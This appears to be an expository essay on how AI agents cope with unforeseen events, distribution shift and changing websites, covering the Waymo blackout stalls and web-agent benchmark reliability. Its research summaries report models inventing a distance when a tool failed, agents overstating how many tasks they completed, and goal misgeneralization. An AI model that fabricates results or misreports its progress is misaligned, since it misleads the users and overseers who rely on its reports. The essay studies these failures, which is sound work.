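A Bayesian can respond by adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something not on this list", and giving it a small probability. This keeps the agent from becoming certain that one of its listed explanations is correct. But the agent also needs to know what would follow if the catch-all were true. Suppose Savage's cook values each egg in the omelet at 1 point, counts washing a saucer as a loss of 0.5, and thinks the sixth egg has a 5% chance of being rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is worth 5.7 points on average, and using the saucer is worth 5.45. If the cook moves 1% of the probability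 from "good" to "something else", the bowl is still the better choice unless the unknown problem would do at least 24.5 points more harm there than in the saucer. The cook cannot estimate that harm without some idea of what the problem is. The cook also cannot say how likely an odd smell would be if the catch-all were true, so it is unclear how much the smell should raise the catch-all's probability.

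*Universal priors* avoid an unspecified catch-all by including every environment that a computer program can describe. Ray Solomonoff developed the idea for prediction in the 1960s, and Marcus Hutter later extended it to agents that act. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment ν, then ν receives a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), so simpler environments get more weight. The combined prediction for a sequence x is

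ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability of x in environment ν. Blackouts, new species and changing rules are all included if some program can generate the resulting observations, even if nobody has a name for them. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. If the true environment has a program of 10,000 bits, the agent's total prediction error, measured in bits, can therefore exceed that of someone who knew the true probabilities by at most 10,000, however long it runs.

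This is the most complete of the replies, but no computer can calculate the prior exactly, and approximations lose part of the guarantee. The weights also depend on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that with some choices of language, the agent will keep following an arbitrary policy as long as it brings enough reward, because the prior makes any deviation look disastrous. The error bound also limits only how many surprises the agent will have, not how much harm they do, so a car could crash while its predictions were still improving.

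Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, helped develop a more practical reply. In 2005, he, Brian Milch and colleagues introduced BLOG, a language for *open-universe* probability models. In an ordinary model, the designer lists the objects in advance. In BLOG, the number of objects can be uncertain, and the program can work out from its observations how many there are and which observations refer to the same one. For example, a designer could assume that the number of pedestrians hidden behind a parked truck follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of 0.5. The probability of at least one hidden pedestrian is then 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, even though the car has not detected anyone.

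Such models can represent new individuals without reserving a fixed number of spare entries. But the designer still has to say what kinds of objects exist, how many of each to expect and how they behave. A model of pedestrians and cars can include a pedestrian who has not been observed before, but not a delivery robot if the designer left that kind of object out. Calculation is also difficult because the number of possible worlds may be infinite, so programs often have to rely on random samples.

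### Revising the list after a discovery

Ordinary Bayesian updating does not cover the discovery of a new possibility, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation, which they called *reverse Bayesianism*. When evidence rules out a possibility, a Bayesian divides its probability among the others in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø reverse this step by taking probability from the old possibilities in proportion and giving it to the new one, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same.

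Suppose a car's software has two explanations for a dark traffic light, a broken signal with probability 0.8 and roadwork with probability 0.2. Its designers then add a citywide power cut and give it a probability of 0.5. Under the rule, the other two fall to 0.4 and 0.1, which keeps their ratio at 4 to 1. The rule does not determine the power cut's probability, so the designers need some other basis for the 0.5.

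Keeping the old ratios is not always reasonable either. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give the example of a man who sees his partner entering his best friend's house when she had said she was working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for him. This possibility makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, because it gives an innocent explanation of what he saw. Karni and Vierø's later work also considers people who expect to discover something new without knowing what it is. This raises the same problem as the catch-all, which is how to value consequences that nobody can describe.

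### Does broad training make up for a short list?

Lehman and colleagues accept that modern language models work remarkably well in many situations because they train on a wide range of text and can generalize. But they argue that the models still struggle with tasks that are poorly represented in their training data. One of their examples is ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to require new skills. This example gives little support to their claim, because they acknowledge that ARC was difficult for language models "until recently" and cite the high score of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024, a month before their paper appeared.

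Solving a new puzzle is easier in one respect than dealing with an unforeseen event, because a puzzle is presented as having a rule to find. In the open world, an agent may first have to detect that its usual assumptions no longer hold. An event that the designer overlooked may also be covered in the model's training data. For example, a designer may forget about power cuts, but a model trained on news reports has been trained on many accounts of them. A clean test would therefore need a kind of event that first appeared after the model's training ended and was not a new combination of familiar parts. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether training on texts about uncertainty, including Knight's own work, helps a model handle it.

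### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in traffic lanes and intersections.

Waymo had already planned for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

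Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to California's transport regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level, and cars began to wait at intersections for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. The fleet had 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, although some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

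The difficulty was that so many cars needed help at once. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help in 1% of minutes. Remote workers then receive about 8 requests a minute, and if the cars need help independently, a team that can answer 20 a minute will rarely fall behind. If a blackout raises the rate to 5% for every car, 40 requests arrive each minute and the queue at first grows by 20 a minute. A simulation of a single car would show only that it asked for help a little more often.

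Other people had foreseen the main features of the situation that Waymo described to the regulator as a "novel challenge". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable" in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He and Matt Wansley had earlier called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and robotaxis blocking the road. Eleven months before the blackout, Lehman and colleagues had published their warning about hundreds of cars failing on the same day.

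The stalled Waymo vehicles also made emergency services' work harder while the power cut increased the need for those services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the outage. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Smith and Wansley's call for planning covered much of this, but Waymo's hotline was not ready for it.

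The case supports Lehman and colleagues' criticism that training and testing one agent at a time can hide the risk of many failing together, but it gives little support to the claim that such risks cannot have probabilities. Records of past blackouts exist, and a Bayesian with a model of the whole fleet could have estimated how often a blackout would overwhelm the remote workers. A general rule to be careful in unfamiliar situations would not have been enough either, because a car that stops in an intersection creates a new hazard, whereas a forager can safely leave a strange mushroom alone. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, told city supervisors that the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals had together caused the problem.

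Waymo's remedies mostly follow the anticipate-and-train approach. The company can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, so they don't have to request help at each dark signal, as Jain explains in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo's filing describes another new measure, which alerts staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. An alert triggered by a surge in requests of any kind would work even if nobody had thought of the cause. The cars would still need to reach the remote workers, though, and Smith points out that a power cut could also take down the wireless network.

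## What happens when deployment differs from training?

Waymo's confirmation checks worked in small power cuts and failed in a large one. The failure is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which designers train or test a system and those in which it later operates. Large blackouts are rare, but a web agent may face a smaller shift every time a site owner moves a button.

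### Shifts in classifiers and in agents

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of shift for a classifier, a program that assigns a label y to an input x. The part-picking robot, which labels pictures of parts as sound or defective, could meet all of them:

- *Covariate shift*: P(x) changes, but P(y | x) does not. The factory installs new lamps, so the pictures look different, although the right label for any given picture is the same as before.
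- *Label shift*: P(y) changes, but P(x | y) does not. A bad batch arrives, so defects become more common but look the way they always did.
- *Concept shift*: P(y | x) changes. The factory tightens its standards, and a scratch that used to be acceptable now counts as a defect.

The robot corrects for label shift by keeping a running estimate of the probability of a bad batch. It can correct for concept shift only if someone tells it about the new standard or gives it newly labeled parts.

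More can change for an agent, because each part of a POMDP can shift separately. Here are some examples for a web agent that shops for its users:

| Part of the POMDP | What shifts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | How often each kind of task comes up | Users who used to order shoes begin to order medicine |
| Observations | P(o \| s) | The search box shrinks to an icon |
| Actions | The set A | The payment tool gets a new name |
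| Transitions | P(s′ \| s, a) | A click that used to open a product now only selects it |
| Rewards | R(s, a, s′) | Users begin to care more about fast delivery than about price |

A shift in starting states resembles covariate shift, since the best action in each situation stays the same. Shifts in transitions or rewards are closer to concept shift, because the best action in a situation may change. A redesigned page can resemble either kind of shift. An unfamiliar icon only changes how the page looks, but if a familiar icon acquires a new meaning, the agent's old response to it is wrong.

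### How errors compound

Mislabeling a picture does not change which picture a classifier receives next, but an agent that clicks the wrong link lands on a different page. If that page never appeared in its training examples, the agent is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and has a 1% chance of going wrong at each one. If it always recovers immediately, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.3. If it never recovers, every step after the first error is also wrong, and the expected number is 4.2. For a small error rate ε and a task of T steps, the expected number is about εT with immediate recovery and εT²/2 with none, so without recovery, doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the expected number of wrong steps. A shift between training and deployment can make this worse by raising ε and by making recovery harder.

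Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same mechanism in agents that use software tools. If a tool returns something unexpected, the result becomes part of the history that the agent uses to make all its later decisions.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues drew attention to another kind of failure, *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills after a shift but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In their best-known example, a video-game agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran skillfully to the end.

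### Tools that change

Lv and colleagues study four shifts that agents that use tools can face. The users' requests, the tools, or the feedback the tools return can change, or the whole domain can change, which changes all three together. To test these shifts separately, the researchers built a sandbox, a closed simulation, with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool finds a place's name from its phone number, another finds its coordinates from its name, and others calculate distances and ticket prices. Answering a question can take up to six steps. The researchers replaced the real names and phone numbers with random ones so that a model could not answer from memory.

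They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 6,050 samples and tested it on another 880. They trained one copy by *supervised fine-tuning*, or imitating examples of correct tool use, and another by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the correct format. Before this training, the model answered 29% of the test questions correctly. The supervised copy reached 82% and the reinforcement-learning copy 91%.

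The researchers then changed the sandbox without retraining either copy. They sorted the changes into four tiers:

- *Perception* is understanding requests and tool descriptions.
- *Interaction* is responding to feedback.
- *Reasoning* is combining tools under changed rules.
- *Internalization* is carrying a method over to a new domain and recognizing when a task is impossible.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after some of these changes. Several rows are averages over tests that altered different tools.

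| Tier | Change | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Requests contain irrelevant chat | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Perception | A tool has a random code for a name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Perception | A familiar tool has a new purpose | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Interaction | A tool returns nothing | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Interaction | An error message recommends another tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
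| Reasoning | A price tool applies a new discount | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Reasoning | The chain of look-ups runs backward | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalization | The same kind of task in a medical setting | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Many questions did not need the altered tool, so the effect on those that did was larger than these averages suggest.

In one test, the distance calculator kept its name, but its new description said that it returned only the distance between Beijing and Shanghai. A new tool calculated other distances. Both copies sometimes called the old tool anyway, and the supervised copy did so more often. Lv and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate tool names with situations instead of using the descriptions. Feedback in its training examples had always confirmed that the previous step worked, so the examples didn't teach it to change course. During reinforcement learning, by contrast,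 a model that ignored an error message usually lost its reward.

Reinforcement learning did not help with everything. Irrelevant chat in the requests lowered the score of the copy trained that way by 30 percentage points, compared with only 7 for the supervised copy. Both copies did badly when the look-ups ran backward, even though the tool descriptions gave the new order. Halfway through its training, the supervised copy answered only 13% of these questions correctly, down from 20% before any training.

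Training also made the model less likely to decline questions it could not answer. When an essential tool failed and had no substitute, the original model declined to answer in 12.2% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the supervised copy. In one case, when the distance tool was unavailable, the supervised copy reported a distance of 10,343.2 meters as if it had calculated it. The reinforcement-learning copy reported that the tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of 10,000 meters. Neither copy had learned when to decline, because every question in training had an answer.

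Because a simulation might exaggerate such problems, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a commercial service for driving distances and retrained both copies. They found the same patterns.

### Websites that look different

Most websites change too slowly for an ordinary experiment to capture the change. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) therefore uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions. Five versions imitate successive periods of web design, from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth has a minimal design. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, which makes 1,386 tasks.

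The steps needed to reach a goal can differ between versions of a site. In the oldest encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds only exact matches. In the fifth version of the news site, the user has to click an icon before typing a search. The older shops put product details on separate pages, while the newer ones put them in tabs. Despite these differences, the people who tried the tasks completed 97.1% of them in every version.

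Ishmam and Marino trained Qwen-3 4B, an even smaller language model, to imitate successful runs by GPT-5. The percentage of tasks it completed depended on which versions those runs came from:

| Training | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | V6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
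| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

After training on version 1, the model did progressively worse on pages from later design periods. The untrained model's score hardly varied across these periods, so the newer pages were not much harder. Training on version 1 raised the model's score on that version by one percentage point and cut its score on version 5 by nearly half.

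The effect of a redesign also depends on the agent's sensors. As with drift, the size of the shift depends on both the agent and the environment. When Qwen-3 VL 8B, a model that can process images, received each page as a text outline, it completed between 19.4% and 27.5% of tasks across versions of the sites. When it received screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links, it completed between 2.6% and 21.4%. The sites' appearance had changed much more than their underlying text.

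### Websites that respond differently

A page can also look familiar but respond differently. Chen and colleagues tested this with 355 tasks on their own copies of GitLab (which programmers use to manage projects), Magento (which runs online shops) and WordPress (which publishes websites). Agents first learned skills on one version of a site, then attempted the tasks on both that version and another, such as a newer release or a different visual theme.

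On each version, the researchers ran the tasks in three conditions. One was unperturbed. In *perceptual shift*, they rearranged the layout and altered the hidden labels that programs use to find buttons. In *execution shift*, pop-up windows blocked the agent's clicks. The researchers checked by hand that every task still had a solution in each condition. The first two rows are averages over four methods of learning skills. The last row covers only the three methods that store skills as executable programs:

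| | Unperturbed | Perceptual shift | Execution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 41.0% | 35.2% | 18.7% |
| Steps per task | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| Skill calls that failed | 9.8% | 16.7% | 27.6% |

If a button has moved, the agent can continue with its plan once it finds it, but a pop-up can block the next step even though the plan is correct. The agent then has to notice that its click did nothing, find out why, close the window and resume where it left off. Chen and colleagues point out that repairing a stored skill beforehand would not prevent the interruption, because the pop-up appears only while the agent is working.

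However, the failure of stored skills explains only part of the drop. Two of the four methods called a skill less than once in every five tasks on average. Another, AWM, stores written instructions instead of executable skills, and pop-ups still reduced its success on the original version from 50% to 22%. The pop-ups must therefore have disrupted the agents' ordinary clicks as well.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, compared a wider range of changes and used some larger models. They built 10 websites with 149 tasks and tested eight models in seven conditions. Each score is the percentage of checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, that the agent passed:

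| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.5 | 55.0 | 59.3 | 53.9 |
| Clutter in the page's code | 49.6 | 51.5 | 55.2 | 49.8 |
| Distorted layout | 49.1 | 41.6 | 53.7 | 45.8 |
| Actions fail at random | 45.5 | 47.7 | 51.3 | 46.1 |
| Pop-ups | 39.8 | 42.3 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| Double-click needed, with a notice | 29.0 | 39.0 | 39.4 | 31.3 |
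| Double-click needed, no notice | 23.4 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 26.2 |

In the last two conditions, a single click no longer activated certain buttons and links. When there was no notice, the click only selected them, a clue that something else was needed. People passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions and needed less than one extra step on average to handle the double-clicks. The agents often repeated the action that had failed. A notice explaining the new rule raised the agents' average score by only 5 points.

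Agents also failed to recognize their own failures. Even on the unchanged sites, they reported more successes than they achieved, and when the rules for clicking changed, they reported up to 5.3 times as many. A user who relied on these reports would often believe an unfinished task was done.

In both sets of experiments, agents coped better with changes in what they observed than with most changes in what their actions did. However, there is no common scale for comparing the severity of these changes. Bai and colleagues chose a 35% failure rate for actions and moderate distortion for the layout, and different settings could have produced a different ranking.

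It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the strongest current models. Lv and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, and Ishmam and Marino tested none with more than 12 billion. Both groups needed open models that they could train. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 and two cheaper commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. *StressWeb* comes closest to testing frontier models. It included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

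In *StressWeb*, models that did better on unchanged sites did not reliably lose less when the sites changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score on the unchanged sites but kept 56% of it when links needed an unannounced double-click, while GPT-5.2 kept 42% of its score. But GPT-5.2 also struggled on the unchanged sites, where it took an average of 66 steps and people took 7. Only the same tests on current frontier models could show whether greater ability has made these failures rare.

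### Preparing agents for change

Lv and colleagues reduced the losses by altering 30% of the supervised training data. They made three kinds of alteration:

- A tool returned unexpected feedback, and the example showed how to recover.
- A tool failed with no substitute, and the example ended in a refusal.
- Tools had new names and reworded descriptions.

Giving a familiar tool a new purpose reduced the supervised model's accuracy by 50% relative to unchanged conditions before this treatment, and by 4% afterward. When an error message recommended another tool, the reduction fell from 45% to 5%. After the treatment, the model refused 99.6% of the impossible tasks, up from 0.2%, and still answered most of the solvable questions.

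Each kind of alteration mainly helped with the problem it resembled. A model trained only on the examples of refusal recognized 99.2% of the impossible tasks, but its accuracy still fell by 39% when a familiar tool had a new purpose. The researchers generated the alterations without using the specific changes in the test, but they had chosen the three kinds after diagnosing what went wrong. Lehman and colleagues criticize this approach of anticipating changes and training for them, and the results do not show how the model would handle a kind of change nobody had anticipated.

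They also report an improvement on reversed look-ups. However, the scores they list for the untreated models on this task match their results for the medical setting, so it is unclear how much the treatment helped.

Ishmam and Marino trained their agent on several versions of each site. After training on versions 1 to 5, it scored 29.7% on version 6, which it had not seen, compared with 12.9% after training on version 1 alone. Some of this gain probably came from having about five times as many demonstrations. The model trained on five versions also scored higher on version 1, with 31.7% against 23.0%.

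They prove a bound that separates the benefit of more examples from the benefit of more versions. Suppose that a designer trains an agent on k versions, with M examples from each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected loss on a new version exceeds its average loss in training by at most

B √(log(4N/δ)/2) × (1/√(kM) + 1/√k).

The loss measures how poorly the agent imitates its teacher. B is the largest possible loss on one example, and N is the number of different policies the agent's network can represent. The first term in the last pair of parentheses reflects the limited number of examples, and the second reflects the limited number of versions. With 10,000 examples from one version, the two terms add up to 1.01. A million examples from that version would reduce the sum only to 1.001, but splitting the original 10,000 evenly across five versions would reduce it to 0.46.

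B and N are so large for a real language model that the bound guarantees little. The bound also limits imitation errors rather than failed tasks, and it assumes that old and new versions are independent draws from the same distribution, whereas real designs develop from earlier ones.

A second bound doesn't need the assumption about random draws. Under this bound, an agent's loss on a new version is at most its loss on any training version plus the *discrepancy* between the two versions, which is the largest difference in loss that any of the agent's possible policies would show between them. This is consistent with how the model trained on version 1 got steadily worse as the design moved further from it. But nobody can estimate the discrepancy without data from the new version, so a designer can't use the bound to predict how badly the next redesign will affect an agent.

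Collecting demonstrations for every version would take a lot of human time. Ishmam and Marino instead had a person correct a general plan once for each goal, which took 27 seconds on average. Recording a demonstration by hand took nearly two minutes and would have to be repeated for each version. GPT-5 then followed the plans on all six versions and completed 757 of the 768 training tasks. This shows that one plan can work on very different pages, though GPT-5 had the desired answers, so the result doesn't measure how well it would do alone. Updating an agent after each redesign can also make it worse on versions it was trained on before. When the researchers trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, the models' scores on version 6 fell.

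Chen and colleagues changed how the agent chose its next action without changing its training or stored skills. Their method proposes up to two actions, checks whether the current page allows them, and uses a language model to rank them. It is a practical counterpart to SWOP, the idealized method behind their regret bound. With GPT-5 mini, the practical method raised the average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3%.

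The largest gain was for pop-ups on the original version of a site, where success rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. That recovered about a quarter of the 26 percentage points lost to the pop-ups. On the other version, success rose from 17.8% to 20.0%, which recovered less than a tenth of the loss. Checking whether an action is possible helps an agent avoid a useless click, but the agent still has to find a way past the obstacle.

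### Six versions with the same labels

On the textbook's dimensions, all six *TIMEWARP* versions are essentially the same: partially observable, single-agent, deterministic, sequential, static and discrete. Ishmam and Marino describe each one as a POMDP with the same kinds of observations and actions. Yet the model trained on version 1 completed 23.0% of tasks there and 9.7% on version 5. The score had already fallen to 15.2% on version 4, so the whole drop can't be attributed to version 5's pop-up advertisements, which could make its shop count as dynamic.

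The known/unknown dimension does not explain why the model trained on version 1 did so much worse on version 5 than the untrained model, which scored 18.8%. Neither model had learned how version 5 works, so the environment was unknown to both.

Those two scores come from the same environment, so the difference between them must come from how each model's training relates to version 5. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the designer optimized the agent for an environment class that contained only version 1, then used it outside that class. But the environment class is not one of the textbook's seven dimensions, and the labels do not help a designer decide which versions the class should include.

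Russell and Norvig could also reply that the dimensions were meant to guide the choice of design, not to predict scores. This is a fair answer to part of the objection. A chess program's task environment has the same seven labels whether the opponent is a beginner or a grandmaster, and the program's different results against them would not count against the classification.

The best design for a web agent depends partly on how often a site changes, which the textbook's seven labels leave out. On a site that never changes, an agent can store the exact clicks that complete a routine task and repeat them with little computation. If the owner redesigns the site every year, that recording will stop working, while a plan such as "search for the product, then read its description" may last through several redesigns.

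## Can agents be measured reliably on the live internet?

A designer has to test an agent on websites to find out how long a stored routine keeps working, or how well the agent copes when the routine fails. One option is a sandbox, such as the old and new page designs that Ishmam and Marino recreated or the altered copies of GitLab and WordPress that Chen and colleagues ran. Testers can reset a sandbox after each attempt and give every agent the same pages, but nothing in it changes unless they change it. The other option is a live benchmark, a standard set of tasks on real websites that the testers do not control. The agent encounters whatever real users encounter that day, so testers cannot repeat a test exactly.

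WebArena, one of the most widely used sandboxes, has four imitation web applications and 812 tasks, with programs that check the results. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists its early scores as 14% for GPT-4 and 78% for people. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), one specialized system reached 61.7% within about eighteen months. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an agent that completed 600 of the 812 tasks (73.9%) in a revised version, WebArena-Verified, including 274 of the 374 that required a lasting change to a site. Sandboxes are well suited to such tasks because testers can't reasonably let agents place hundreds of real orders.

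However, Yuan and colleagues point out that WebArena has no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays. Pop-ups more than halved agents' success rate in Chen and colleagues' tests. Modern websites are also so hard to copy that a sandbox usually contains only a few.

### How a live test goes out of date

Mind2Web, a benchmark from 2023, has 2,350 tasks and saved copies of the pages needed to complete them. About a year after its release, *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tried 780 of the tasks on the live sites and found that 96 of them, or 12%, had become impossible. The 780 left out tasks that mentioned specific dates or times, so the rate for the whole benchmark was probably higher.

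They also dropped 142 tasks that were ambiguous or hard to grade, and turned the remaining 542 into a live benchmark called Mind2Web-Live. Over three months, 7 of these tasks expired and 11 others needed a new sequence of steps. At that pace, about 13% of the tasks would need repair or removal each year.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, later checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had outdated recorded solutions. A person may still be able to complete a task whose recorded clicks no longer work, so the share of tasks that had become impossible may be lower than 47%.

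A task can also remain possible while its answer changes. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (*Emergence WebVoyager*, 2026) found many such cases when they audited WebVoyager, a popular live benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 websites. One task is to find locksmiths in Texas City that are open now, so the right answer depends on the hour. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. Testers have replaced them with dates they chose themselves, and the choice affects the difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time.

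Results also depend on where the test runs. Pan and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-3.5 on the same 104 tasks through internet connections in three countries. It completed 16.5% of them from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.65% from the United Kingdom, a difference of 13 tasks between the highest and lowest. They do not isolate the cause, but Akkil and colleagues describe several possible causes. Cookie notices required by European law can cover a page, some shopping sites change their language, and ESPN's homepage shows different sports in different countries. Many WebVoyager results are published without the test location.

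Some sites try to keep agents out, for example by limiting how many requests a visitor can make or by presenting a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from software. Xue and colleagues excluded tasks on sites with strong protection, while the developers of the agent Agent-E counted a CAPTCHA as a failure. Excluding blocked tasks gives a better measure of an agent's skill at navigation, but it omits failures that users would encounter. Akkil and colleagues expect more sites to restrict agents as agents become more common. If so, the spread of agents will change the environment in which they are tested.

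### Why scores on WebVoyager were so high

By early 2025, several developers had reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager. To check whether agents were really that good, Xue and colleagues created Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They tested six agents and had at least two people grade every attempt, with a third to settle disagreements. The table compares three of the agents' WebVoyager scores, as their developers reported them, with the new results. The last two columns show the scores from WebJudge, an automatic judge that Xue and colleagues developed, when it ran on two different language models:

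| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web, human graders | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, scored 30.7% when humans graded it, and most of the newer agents scored no higher. Only Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7, which scored 56.3%, did much better.

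Part of the explanation is that WebVoyager's tasks were easier. Xue and colleagues built a program that could only type a query into Google, open a result and look for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the main experiment, the researchers told the agents not to use Google, so that the test would measure how well the agents could navigate a site.

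Automatic grading raised some scores too. WebVoyager's judge is a language model that reads the agent's final answer and looks at its screenshots. If the agent falsely reports that it applied a filter, the judge may accept this as true. With GPT-4o, this judge agreed with human graders on 73.9% of attempts. WebJudge ignores the final answer. It lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and grades the attempt from those screenshots and the agent's actions. With o4-mini, it agreed with human graders on 85.7% of attempts.

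Even a judge that usually agrees with people can give a misleading score. Suppose it accepts 20% of failed attempts and rejects 5% of successful ones. An agent that completes 30% of its tasks would then score

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 42.5%,

although the judge would agree with people about 84.5% of its attempts. An agent that completes 90% would score 87.5%, so the judge would shrink a difference of 60 percentage points to 45.

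The programs that grade sandbox tests make mistakes as well. Xue and colleagues reproduce figures from an earlier comparison in which people judged that Claude 3.7 had completed 55.1% of a sample of WebArena tasks, while under the benchmark's own rules the figure was 30.8%.

Developers also ran WebVoyager in different ways. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of these merely difficult. A score of 89% on the remaining 588 tasks is about 523 successes, which would be 81% of the original 643. The developers then had people recheck only the attempts that their automatic judge had marked as failed or uncertain, which could raise the score but not lower it. The developers of another agent, Skyvern, changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars.

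### A standard way to run the test

Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark to remove these differences. Emergence WebVoyager has 535 tasks and sets the following rules:

- Each task names the website that the agent has to use. In the original, an agent that failed on a recipe site could search the rest of the web.
- A script sets dates relative to the day of the test, such as a hotel stay that begins in 20 days.
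- A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent. Testers may repeat a task after an outage or a block, but not after the agent's own mistake.
- Each task comes with written criteria for success, and people grade the results.

They also clarified instructions such as "book a hotel" when the aim was only to find one, and replaced trivia questions that a model could answer from memory. They recommend running the test from the United States. Their human graders agreed with each other 95.9% of the time.

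Under these rules, Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. It completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% on Booking.com. The tasks, rules and graders all changed at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 18-point drop. But the result is fairly close to Operator's 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web, which suggests the original figure was the outlier.

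### How far scores have moved

A web agent's score depends on both its language model and its *framework*, the software that gives the model instructions, shows it pages and carries out its actions. In late 2025, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which took 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000. On one benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, they used two frameworks. With Claude Sonnet 4, SeeAct completed 36.7% of tasks for $246, while Browser-Use completed 40.0% for $1,577. Anthropic's models did better with Browser-Use, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct.

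The dollar amounts may be too high. According to an October 2026 notice on Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, which publishes these runs, the reported costs include some double counting.

Scores have risen steeply since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* page, which collects published results, lists 97.0% for Browser Use's cloud service. The earlier Browser Use agent scored 30.0% with human graders. Steel warns that OpenAI and Browser Use used different automatic judges, so their scores are not directly comparable. OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, asks developers to use o4-mini for automatic grading so that results are easier to compare.

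Generous grading is unlikely to explain most of the rise. In Xue and colleagues' tests, WebJudge overestimated success rates by at most about 10.5 points, for Operator. If OpenAI's judge overestimated by as much, GPT-5.4 would still have completed about 82% of the tasks, 21 points more than Operator. Small models have improved as well. In June 2026, *OpenWebRL* (2026) reported that a model with about 4 billion parameters averaged 68.4% on Online-Mind2Web, WebVoyager and a shopping benchmark, with a limit of 30 steps per task.

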